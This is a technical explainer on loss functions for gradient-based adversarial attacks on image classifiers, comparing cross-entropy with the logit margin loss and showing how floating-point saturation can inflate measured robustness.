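# Loss functions for iterative gradient attacks on image classifiers

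## What does an iterative attack maximize?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier assigns it to the wrong class. An attacker who knows the network's weights usually makes one with an iterative gradient attack, which tries to maximize a quantity called the loss function. The attack computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases the loss, and repeats. Researchers run such attacks mostly to measure how robust models are. With a poor loss function, the attack fails on images that a better attack would have made the model misclassify, so the model looks more robust than it is.

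An image classifier converts pixel values into one number per class. These numbers are the logits, written z, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define a classifier in just this way before attacking it. Logits can be of any size and either sign, so it is common to convert them into softmax probabilities, written p, which are positive and sum to one. For a model with K classes, the probability of class i is

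p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a model with four classes gives an image the logits (10, 6, 4, 2), and the first class is the true one. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so we can subtract 10 from each before taking exponentials, which gives 1, 0.0183, 0.0025 and 0.0003. Dividing by their sum, 1.0211, gives probabilities of about 0.979, 0.018, 0.002 and 0.0003, so the model is correct and nearly certain. The runner-up, meaning the wrong class with the highest logit, is the second class. The logit gap is the true class's logit minus the runner-up's, which here is 10 − 6 = 4. An attack succeeds on this image once it pushes the gap below zero.

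### One step of the attack

An attack needs a limit on how much it can change an image, because otherwise it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) define this limit as a set of allowed perturbations to each image. They study the L-infinity ball, which lets every pixel value change by up to a fixed budget ε. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is eight brightness levels up or down in an 8-bit image. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in an image (32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels) at once. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers under this budget, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models there, published between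 2018 and 2024.

Once the set is fixed, an adversarial example is any valid image in it that the model misclassifies. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines a targeted attack as one that must produce a specific wrong class chosen in advance.

The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Despite the name it climbs, because the attacker wants a high loss. One step is

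x_new = Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) ).

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image, with one entry per pixel value. The sign function replaces each entry by +1, −1 or 0, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest value inside it. Suppose a pixel starts at brightness level 120, the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2 levels. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) also uses a step of a quarter of the budget. If the gradient entry stays positive, the pixel moves to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection puts it back at 128. The attack commonly starts from a random point in the ball and runs for between twenty steps and a thousand or more. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) adds momentum to this step and halves the step size when too few recent steps have raised the loss. After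 each halving, it resumes from the image with the highest loss so far.

The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the L-infinity constraint lets each pixel value change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. To a first approximation, the loss therefore rises most when every pixel value changes by ε in the direction of its own gradient entry, however small that entry is. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived the one-step version of the attack from this argument and used it to explain why invisible changes to an image can noticeably change a classifier's output. If the gradient entries have average magnitude m over n pixel values, the loss rises by about εmn, which is roughly 96m for a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255.

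So scaling the whole gradient down does not change PGD's step, unless an entry becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero and the pixel stops moving. The step depends on how the loss weights the logits. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual logits, and the weight on each logit is the rate at which the loss rises when that logit rises. Two losses that are both high when the model errs can weight the same four logits differently, and so can move a pixel in opposite directions.

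The margin loss and cross-entropy can move the same pixel in opposite directions. In the running example, suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises the true class's logit at rate 1, raises the runner-up's at rate 1.1, lowers the third class's at rate 2 and leaves the fourth's unchanged. The margin loss, the runner-up's logit minus the true class's, has weights (−1, 1, 0, 0), so the pixel's gradient entry is −1 + 1.1 = 0.1 and the attack brightens it. Cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, has weights proportional to (−1, 0.87, 0.12, 0.02) at these logits. Its entry is proportional to −1 + 0.96 − 0.24 = −0.28, so the attack darkens the pixel. Brightening slightly narrows the gap to the runner-up, while darkening slightly widens that gap but quickly narrows the one to the third class. Which step is better depends on which wrong class the attack can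 reach within its budget.

### Why the attack cannot maximize the error itself

The attacker wants a misclassification, which either happens or doesn't. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, write this as a function of the logits that equals 1 when some wrong class has a logit at least as high as the true class's, and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is zero on both sides of the decision boundary and undefined on the boundary itself. For example, suppose the first logit belongs to the true class and a small change to the image moves the logits from (10, 6, 4, 2) to (9.9, 6.1, 4, 2). The attack has made progress, because the gap between the top two logits has shrunk from 4 to 3.8, but the function stays at 0. An attack that follows gradients therefore needs a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that it maximizes in place of the error.

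Cross-entropy was the obvious candidate because networks already train on it. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that its justification in training does not carry over to attacks. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a misclassified image and 0 otherwise. Making this bound small in training forces the error to be small, but making it larger in an attack need not increase the error.

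The distinction also matters for adversarial training, the most successful defense, in which the developer attacks each training image and then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the attacked version correctly. Mądry and colleagues state this as the min-max problem of finding the weights that minimize the highest loss an attacker can reach inside the allowed set. To test whether PGD reaches that maximum, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima. The experiment supports the claim that PGD maximizes cross-entropy well, but it does not settle whether the misclassified images are where cross-entropy is highest.

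Evaluations report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. For a given model, a stronger attack gives a lower figure. The figure is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, since an image that survives one attack may fall to another. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because a single working attack refutes the defense. The paper covers nine defenses accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference, seven of which relied on gradient masking, where the gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Better attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Evaluators therefore now tend to report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, instead of a single PGD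 run.

### Three tests for a loss

A good attack loss is high only when the image is misclassified, has a gradient that isn't lost to rounding error, and stays the same when the logits are shifted or rescaled in a way that leaves every prediction unchanged.

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values mean strictly stronger attacks. They note that even a perfect optimizer of an inconsistent loss may return an image that the model classifies correctly, and they list this problem under five of the thirteen published defenses they re-examined. Cross-entropy is inconsistent whenever there are more than two classes, and Le and colleagues give the exact range where its value is ambiguous. With K classes, it can be as low as log 2 (0.69) on a misclassified point and arbitrarily close to log K on a correctly classified one. For ten classes, log K is 2.30, so an image with a cross-entropy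 of 1.5 could be classified correctly or incorrectly. For 1,000 classes, the ambiguous range extends to 6.9.

Robey and colleagues describe cases in which a correct prediction has a higher cross-entropy than a wrong one. For example, a 1,000-class model might give the true class a probability of 0.002 and every other class 0.001 or less. Its prediction is correct, but its cross-entropy is 6.2. If it instead gives the true class 0.499 and a wrong class 0.501, its prediction is wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.70. An attacker who could reach both points and maximized cross-entropy would choose the first, where the attack fails. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same problem with a small classifier on points in the plane. The attack starts from (0, −1) and can move the input a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. The exact maximum of cross-entropy is at a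 shift of (0, 0.8), where the prediction is still correct, while the exact maximum of the margin is at a shift of about (0.57, 0.57), where the classifier errs.

The margin loss is negative on every correctly classified point and zero or positive on every misclassified one, counting ties as errors. Robey and colleagues prove that if the highest margin over the whole allowed set is positive, the image that attains it is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists. The proof concerns the true maximum, which PGD is not guaranteed to find on a real network. The counterexamples to cross-entropy use probabilities and a classifier chosen to make the point, so they show that maximizing cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example that exists, but not how often this happens on trained models.

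A loss may have a useful gradient in theory that a computer cannot represent. PGD can use tiny gradient entries because it needs only their signs, but the sign of zero is zero, so an entry that becomes zero gives the pixel no direction to move. Croce and Hein show that this happens with cross-entropy when the true class's probability is close to one, a state known as saturation. The problem also occurs outside laboratory benchmarks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on voting, counted zero gradients over 20 steps of PGD on 500 examples per class and traced them to 32-bit floating-point numbers, the usual format for neural networks. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, names two main sources of the error: underflow, where a number is too small for the format to hold, and rounding. Rounding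 can also give a nonzero entry the wrong sign when that entry is a small difference between larger numbers, which moves the pixel the wrong way.

Adding the same constant to every logit or multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change the predicted class. The table shows both operations applied to the running example.

| Change to the logits | Logits | True class's probability | Logit gap |
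|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 6, 4, 2) | 0.979 | 4 |
| Add 100 | (110, 106, 104, 102) | 0.979 | 4 |
| Divide by 10 | (1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.375 | 0.4 |
| Multiply by 10 | (100, 60, 40, 20) | 1 minus about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 40 |

The model predicts the first class in all four rows. Applying any one of these changes to a model's logits on every image would leave its predictions, and therefore its adversarial examples, unchanged. A shift changes neither the probabilities nor the gap. Rescaling changes both, and in the last row the true class's probability is so close to one that 32-bit arithmetic stores it as exactly one. An attack whose loss depends on the scale of the logits can therefore give different robust accuracies for two models that make identical predictions.

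## Why does cross-entropy stop guiding the attack on confident models?

Cross-entropy gradually saturates as a model's logit gap grows. Its computed gradient first points in the wrong direction and later becomes exactly zero.

### The gradient as a sum over wrong classes

Written in logits, the cross-entropy of an image with true class y is

CE = −z_y + log( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) ).

When the logit z_i rises, the logarithm rises at rate p_i. The gradient with respect to the image is therefore

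∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Croce and Hein give the gradient in this form. Since the probabilities sum to one, 1 − p_y equals the total probability of the wrong classes, and we can divide the first term among them:

∇CE = Σ p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y).

Each difference ∇z_i − ∇z_y is the direction that most quickly raises the logit of wrong class i relative to that of the true class y. The cross-entropy gradient is the sum of these differences, each weighted by the probability of its wrong class. For the logits (10, 6, 4, 2), with the true class first, the three weights are 0.0179, 0.0024 and 0.0003, which sum to 0.0207.

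The total weight is 1 − p_y, so the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Doubling the four logits cuts the total weight from 0.0207 to 0.00034. Beyond that, each extra unit of logit gap divides the total weight by roughly 2.7.

### Where 32-bit arithmetic breaks down

In 32-bit floating point, the next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, so adding less than half that step (2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸) to 1 gives exactly 1. Software usually computes softmax relative to the largest logit, which means adding exp(−gap) to 1, where the gap is the true class's logit minus the largest wrong one. Once the gap exceeds 24 × log 2, or 16.6, the sum and the true class's probability both round to 1. Rounding the exact probability instead would move the threshold to 17.3, because numbers just below 1 are closer together. If several wrong classes have similar logits, their combined probability is larger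 and the threshold can rise by a unit or two.

Past this threshold, p_y − 1 is zero and the true-class term disappears from the gradient. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) points out that the wrong-class terms remain because computing them does not involve subtracting two nearly equal numbers. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), which studies networks that start to generalize long after memorizing their training data, calls the rounding "Softmax Collapse" and shows that the loss also becomes exactly zero.

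The wrong-class terms round to zero only at a much larger logit gap. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number with full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, about 10⁻³⁸, which corresponds to a gap of 87. Smaller numbers lose digits, and past a gap of 104 they round to zero. On hardware that treats these smaller numbers as zero, the terms vanish past a gap of 87. The table shows both failures in the running example. The weights are the rates at which the computed loss changes with each logit.

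| Logits multiplied by | Logit gap | Exact value of 1 − p_y | Computed weight on true class | Computed weight on runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.0207 | −0.0207 | 0.0179 |
| 10 | 40 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 30 | 120 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³ | 0 | 0 |

With the logits multiplied by 30, all three wrong-class weights are zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. With the logits multiplied by 10, PGD still moves, but in a direction that ignores the true class. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the true class's logit at rate 1 and the runner-up's at rate 0.5. The correct gradient entry is proportional to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the attack should darken the pixel. Without the true-class term, the entry is proportional to +0.5, so the attack brightens the pixel and widens the gap between the true class's logit and the runner-up's.

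The rounding error also distorts the gradient in another way. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the cross-entropy loss, so the weights in its gradient should sum to zero. After the rounding, they sum to the total wrong-class probability, and a step that raises all the logits together counts as progress. *Grokking or Glitching* (2026), a study of sudden jumps in the loss during training, finds the same nonzero sum in the updates to a network's last layer.

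A programmer can avoid the first failure by computing the true-class weight as minus the sum of the wrong-class probabilities, which avoids subtracting from 1. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* provides similar code for JAX, a numerical computing library, and reports that it returns accurate values for the loss and true-class gradient where JAX's standard functions return zero. The new code still fails once the exponentials underflow, so it raises the limit on the gap from about 17 to about 87 or more.

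The thresholds depend on the number format, and *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) notes that one can calculate the collapse point from the format's precision. By the same arithmetic as above, the true-class term disappears at a gap of about 7.6 in 16-bit numbers and 36.7 in 64-bit numbers. An evaluator who computes the loss in 16 bits to save time could therefore lose this term on images where 32 bits would preserve it.

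The gradient also loses accuracy before it reaches the threshold. Yu bounds the relative error by dividing the largest possible rounding error, 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers, by the size of the part of the gradient that closes the gap to the runner-up. If that part is 1 − p_y times a difference of logit gradients of size 1, the bound is about 0.0006 percent at a gap of 4 and about 2 percent at a gap of 12. With 16-bit numbers, it is about 5 percent at a gap of 4. Errors of a few percent can flip the sign only of entries whose positive and negative parts nearly cancel, so most pixels still move the right way until the gap is close to the threshold.

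### What would happen in exact arithmetic

Suppose we multiply all logits by a positive number c and compute without rounding. The share of the gradient's weight that goes to wrong class i is then

exp(c · z_i) / Σ exp(c · z_j),

with the sum again over the wrong classes only. The true class's logit does not appear in this formula. Raising that logit alone makes the model more confident and the gradient shorter, but it does not change how cross-entropy divides its weight among the wrong classes. PGD's next step would therefore be exactly the same. So saturation is a numerical failure. Nothing in the mathematics of cross-entropy makes a confident model's gradient point nowhere.

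Scaling all the logits by c changes the direction of the cross-entropy gradient. In the running example, the ratio of the runner-up's share to the third class's is exp(c · (6 − 4)), which is 7.4 at c = 1 and about 490 million at c = 10. As c grows, the runner-up's share tends to one, provided no other wrong class ties with it, and the direction tends to ∇z_2 − ∇z_1, the gradient of the margin loss, where class 2 is the runner-up. As c shrinks toward zero, the gradient comes to weight every wrong class equally. The shares are about 87, 12 and 2 percent at c = 1, and about 40, 33 and 27 percent at c = 0.1.

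At c = 1, cross-entropy darkens the pixel on which it and the margin loss disagreed. The cross-entropy gradient for that pixel changes sign at about c = 1.7, and for any larger c cross-entropy brightens the pixel, as the margin loss does. With exact arithmetic, a cross-entropy attack on a very confident model would therefore behave almost exactly like a margin-loss attack.

Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss prevents the rounding errors, but it also spreads the gradient over wrong classes that the attack may have no chance of reaching. A model with small logits has this second problem even without rounding errors, and multiplying its logits can then strengthen the attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) attacks a defense that gives some training images more weight than others, and its attack multiplies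 the logits by 10 before the softmax. The paper attributes the benefit to a stronger gradient, but making a gradient longer does not change the signs that PGD uses. A more likely cause, at least where the original gradient was not zero, is that multiplying the logits turns the gradient towards the runner-up class.

### Dividing the logits of two published defenses

Croce and Hein showed how much saturation can distort an evaluation. They took a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019 and divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. They attacked each version on 1,000 test images, using 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry on correctly classified images was exactly zero, and PGD barely worked. Simply dividing the logits made the same attack much stronger.

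Wrong-class terms stay above zero in 32-bit arithmetic up to a gap of about 87, so a gradient that is zero almost everywhere suggests that most of this network's gaps were at least that large. In a separate comparison on the full test set, the network classified 81.30 percent of unmodified images correctly. Six versions of PGD and Auto-PGD, with different step sizes and momentum, maximized cross-entropy on the original logits. All six left the same robust accuracy, 78.94 percent, as we would expect if the steps did nothing. The same attacks on the margin loss lowered it to about 40 percent. An evaluator who tried only cross-entropy would have overstated the network's robustness by almost 39 percentage points, and tuning the step size would not have revealed the error.

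In the companion paper *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) repeated the test on a deeper CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-110 that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss and without adversarial training. PGD on cross-entropy left 90.2 percent robust accuracy with either of two step sizes. After the logits were divided by a million, the same attack left 12.9 percent with the smaller step and 2.5 percent with the larger one. Their FAB attack, which uses differences of logits instead of cross-entropy, left 0.3 percent without rescaling.

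Dividing by a million is far more than is needed to avoid rounding to one. At that scale the wrong classes have almost equal shares, so the attack followed nearly the worst direction that rescaling can produce, yet it still succeeded on almost every image. On this network, the missing gradient hurt the attack far more than spreading its direction across the wrong classes did. The gap between 12.9 and 2.5 percent also shows that the attack still needs a good step size after rescaling.

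### Ordinary networks have the problem too

Conventionally trained networks, not only unusual defenses, can produce such large logits. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found the same failure in these networks and called it the "zero loss" phenomenon. They trained eight networks without explicit regularization on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). They attacked the networks with PGD and with FGSM, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, using a budget of 4/255.

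They then attacked each surviving image again, this time lowering the cross-entropy of the runner-up class instead of raising that of the true class. When the true class's probability is near one, the gradient of the runner-up's log-probability is almost exactly ∇z_2 − ∇z_y. Its weights are close to 1 and −1, so they don't round to zero. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the ordinary PGD attack as many random starts as the combined procedure had attempts.

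The one-step attack, FGSM, improved most. On a small CIFAR-10 network with batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals, robust accuracy under FGSM fell from 28.66 to 9.93 percent. Under PGD it fell from 6.26 to 0.10 percent, the largest drop for PGD among the eight networks. Ordinary PGD already defeated nearly all of these undefended models at this budget, so it had little room to improve.

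On one small CIFAR-10 network, the average logit gap was 7.20 for images where FGSM succeeded and 18.73 for images where it failed. The larger gap is just past the threshold at which 32-bit arithmetic loses the true-class term. The average gradient length was 2.07 when the attack succeeded and 0.034 when it failed. An image with a gap of 18.73 has a cross-entropy below 10⁻⁷, but the images where FGSM failed averaged 0.0011, so some of those images must have much smaller gaps. Saturation probably explains many of these failures but not all.

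A transfer attack on the same network supports the diagnosis. Lee and Chandrakasan created FGSM examples on a second network, trained separately with the same architecture, and used them against the first. The first network's robust accuracy was 13.22 percent under this attack and 14.04 percent under FGSM using its own gradients. An attacker with more information should not do worse, so the result suggests gradient masking, although the difference of 0.8 points is small.

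Dividing the logits also strengthened the attack, but less than switching to the runner-up did. Under FGSM, the small network's robust accuracy was 19.50 percent with the original logits, 13.77 percent after division by 10, 15.38 percent after division by 100, and 10.79 percent with the runner-up as target. Dividing by 100 worked less well than dividing by 10, as we would expect from the analysis in exact arithmetic if the extra division only spreads the gradient over more classes.

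### What makes logits large

Training with cross-entropy encourages large logits. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, multiplying all its logits by a constant above one lowers the loss further. The network can do this by enlarging the weights of its last layer, and only a penalty on large weights, such as weight decay, opposes it. Defensive distillation, an early defense, also enlarged the logits, by training with a softened softmax and then removing the softening.

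Lee and Chandrakasan compared how much different training choices inflate robust accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points robust accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 when they added the runner-up attack. The last column uses an L2 budget, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value.

| Network | FGSM, budget 4/255 | PGD, budget 4/255 | PGD, L2 budget 1.0 |
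|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, no weight decay | 8.71 | 0.87 | 3.79 |
| Same, with weight decay | 4.48 | 0.19 | 2.14 |
| Same, four times as wide, no weight decay | 19.48 | 4.51 | 19.62 |
| Same, with batch normalization, no weight decay | 18.73 | 6.16 | 9.45 |

Weight decay reduced the inflation in all three columns, which fits the explanation that large weights cause it. Width and batch normalization had larger effects, but the experiments do not establish why.

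Differences like these can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about what makes a network robust. In another test, with fixed weight decay, a CIFAR-10 network sixteen times as wide as the smallest one appeared 10.14 points more robust under PGD. The advantage fell to 0.41 points after Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for saturation and for the kinks in the network's activation and pooling functions. Removing most of the weights of a large network trained without weight decay seemed to lower robust accuracy by more than 25 points, but the corrected attacks showed a drop of less than one point. Most of the original network's apparent advantage came from saturated gradients, and the smaller network saturated less.

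Correcting the attack made little difference for adversarially trained networks. A full set of corrections to PGD, including one for attacks that run too few steps, lowered the measured robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network only from 65.58 to 64.82 percent. Adversarial training shows the network attacked images at every step, which probably keeps it from becoming as confident as a normally trained one.

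## What does a logit margin loss change inside projected gradient descent?

The margin loss always weights the runner-up class's logit by +1 and the true class's by −1, so its gradient does not shrink the way cross-entropy's does when the model is confident in the true class.

### Seven objectives for a targeted attack

The margin loss became popular through an attack with a different goal from PGD's. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change δ to an image x that makes a model predict a chosen target class t. An optimizer cannot work directly with the condition "the model predicts t". They therefore replaced it with a function f that should be zero or negative exactly when the condition holds, and minimized

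‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The constant c sets how much reaching the target counts against keeping the change small.

They tried seven versions of f. The table gives the formulas as they appear in the paper. In them, (a)⁺ is the larger of a and 0, and softplus(a) is log(1 + exp(a)), a smooth version of (a)⁺. CE_t is −log p_t, the cross-entropy with the target class t as the label. Each maximum runs over all classes except t. The last column shows the value of f for the logits (10, 6, 4, 2) with the second class as the target. Since the attack minimizes f, lower values are better for the attacker.

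| Objective | Formula | Value in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 − CE_t | −3.02 |
| f2 | (max p_i − p_t)⁺ | 0.96 |
| f3 | softplus(max p_i − p_t) − log 2 | 0.59 |
| f4 | (0.5 − p_t)⁺ | 0.48 |
| f5 | −log(2p_t − 2) | undefined |
| f6 | (max z_i − z_t)⁺ | 4 |
| f7 | softplus(max z_i − z_t) − log 2 | 3.33 |

Two of these formulas, f1 and f5, must contain misprints. In the example, f1 is already negative although the model still predicts the first class, and minimizing it would lower the target's probability. f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. If f5 should be −log(2p_t), its value in the example is 3.33, the same as f7 to two decimals. With only two classes, this corrected f5 and f7 are the same function.

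Carlini and Wagner compared the objectives on 1,000 random instances, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They chose the target class in three ways: the easiest wrong class to reach, a random wrong class, and the hardest. For each attack they searched for a good c in 20 rounds of bisection, running 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimizer, in every round. They also tried three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. For the best objectives, this choice mattered much less than the choice of objective. The ranking was the same on both datasets, so they printed only the MNIST results. The table shows the average Euclidean size of the successful changes, with the success rate in brackets, for the method that computes each pixel with a function whose output always stays in the valid range.

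| Objective | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f2 | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f3 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5 | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| f6 | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f7 | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

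The small averages for f2, f3 and f4 in the last column are misleading because they cover only the few images on which the attack worked. Among the four objectives that always succeeded, f6 needed the smallest changes, and f1 (cross-entropy) needed changes 25 to 29 percent larger. By success rate, f2, f3 and f4 did far worse than cross-entropy, although Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven.

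### Why the logit version won

Carlini and Wagner use the constant c to explain the ranking. The attack moves away from the original image only if c times the slope of f outweighs the penalty for a larger change. A single c works well only if that slope stays roughly the same throughout the attack.

The slope of the probability p_t with respect to its own logit is p_t(1 − p_t), so it changes as the attack proceeds. It is 0.018 in the running example and 0.25 once p_t reaches one half. The range is much wider on real networks, where Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ (one millionth) near the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial example. The weight c therefore had to be very large for the attack to move at all, and it averaged 10⁶ for f4. A little further from the original image, the same c drove the attack quickly towards the target without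 limiting the size of the change.

Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target class's logit changes almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. The slope of f6 is therefore nearly constant, so a single value of c works for the whole search.

This explanation fits f2, f3 and f4. It also fits f1 if Carlini and Wagner used the cross-entropy of the true class, whose gradient saturates as described above. It doesn't fit if f1 is the cross-entropy of the target, because the weight on the target's logit is then 1 − p_t, which is close to one at the start. The paper's notation is unclear on this point because the formula uses the target class, while the note below it defines the loss for the correct class.

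The objective f5 uses a softmax probability and still came within 7 percent of f6 in all three columns. If its formula is −log(2p_t), the logarithm undoes the exponential in the softmax, and the slope is again close to constant. So an objective built on probabilities can work as long as its slope doesn't shrink toward zero when the model is confident. A difference of logits is the simplest way to get such a slope.

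### The same loss with a fixed budget

PGD has no reason to make the change smaller than the budget ε. Any change inside the allowed set is equally good, so the distance term and the constant c both disappear and only the loss remains. Written so that the attacker maximizes it, the untargeted margin loss is

L = z_r − z_y,

where y is the true class and r is the runner-up at the current image. The targeted version is z_t minus the highest other logit. Carlini and Wagner considered only targeted attacks, on the grounds that an untargeted attack is a faster but often less accurate substitute for trying every target.

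The two attacks also produce different measurements. The original CW attack gives the size of the smallest change it could find for each image, while PGD with the margin loss shows only whether the attack succeeded on each image at one budget. Researchers call both attacks CW, so a reader of a results table needs to check which one was used.

The gradient of the margin loss is

∇L = ∇z_r − ∇z_y.

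The margin loss keeps only one of the differences that cross-entropy adds up, the runner-up's, and gives it a weight of one. When the running example's logits are multiplied by 30, cross-entropy's computed gradient is exactly zero, but the margin loss's weights are still (−1, 1, 0, 0). This is why the margin loss worked so much better than cross-entropy on the network of Atzmon and colleagues.

PGD with this loss remains a common choice, including outside image attacks. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that combines the predictions of many separately owned models, some of which an attacker controls. The attacker uses gradient steps to choose the probabilities that the corrupted models report. When the server averaged the outputs of 17 models, four of them corrupted, PGD with the margin loss reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24.6 percent,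 compared with 42.7 percent under the strongest of five other attacks. The comparison doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the loss, because the other five attacks are of a different kind.

Dhasade and colleagues say they preferred the margin loss because it concentrates on the two most likely classes instead of penalizing all classes equally. "Penalizing all classes equally" isn't quite right for cross-entropy, which already gives the runner-up most of the weight in the running example.

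### What kappa does, and why PGD can do without it

The final version of Carlini and Wagner's attack adds a confidence parameter, κ (kappa), to f6. In the maximized, untargeted form, the clipped loss is

L_κ = min(z_r − z_y, κ), with κ ≥ 0.

Once the wrong class leads by κ, the loss stops rising and its gradient becomes zero. This is useful in the original attack because the optimizer then works only on shrinking the change to the image. With κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner's default, the search settles at the decision boundary, where the smallest change is. A larger κ produces more confident mistakes, which they used to test whether images that fool an undefended network also fool one trained with defensive distillation.

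PGD doesn't minimize the size of the perturbation, so clipping the margin loss only stops the attack early. An image that has just crossed the boundary then stays there, perhaps with a margin of 0.001. This counts as a success, but saving the image rounds each pixel to one of 256 brightness levels, and that slight change can restore the correct prediction. Without clipping, PGD uses its remaining steps to widen the margin. Robey and colleagues use the unclipped loss in their attack, BETA, which maximizes the margin separately for each wrong class and keeps the best result.

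Clipping the margin at κ has a small benefit in plain PGD. Once an image reaches the limit, its gradient is zero, so it stops moving and a later step cannot carry it back across the boundary. An attack that saves every successful image gets the same protection without clipping. κ cannot explain why an attack failed, because the margin is negative as long as the model is correct, and a limit at zero or above does not affect negative values.

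### The maximum of the margin and the maximum of cross-entropy

Apart from ties, an adversarial example exists exactly when the highest margin in the allowed set is positive. The proof by Robey and colleagues uses only the definition of the margin, so it holds for any classifier.

Cross-entropy gives only a partial answer. To see why, write it as

CE = log( 1 + Σ exp(z_k − z_y) ),

with the sum over the wrong classes. If the model is wrong, at least one wrong class has a logit as high as the true class's. Its term is at least 1, so the loss is at least log 2. If the model is correct, each of the K − 1 terms is below 1, so the loss is below log K. A cross-entropy below log 2 thus guarantees a correct prediction, and one above log K guarantees a wrong one. *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) proves the first guarantee directly: a loss below log 2 means that the true class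 has more than half of the probability, which leaves too little for any other class to overtake it.

The ambiguous range that Le and colleagues identified lies between the two thresholds. The loss is close to log K when all the logits are almost equal and the true class is slightly ahead. It approaches log 2 when the true class ties with one wrong class and all the others are far below. In a four-class model with the first class true, the logits (5, 4.9, 4.9, 4.9) give a correct prediction with a cross-entropy of 1.31, while (5, 5.1, 0, 0) give a wrong prediction with a cross-entropy of only 0.75. With two classes, the thresholds coincide and cross-entropy is an increasing function of the margin.

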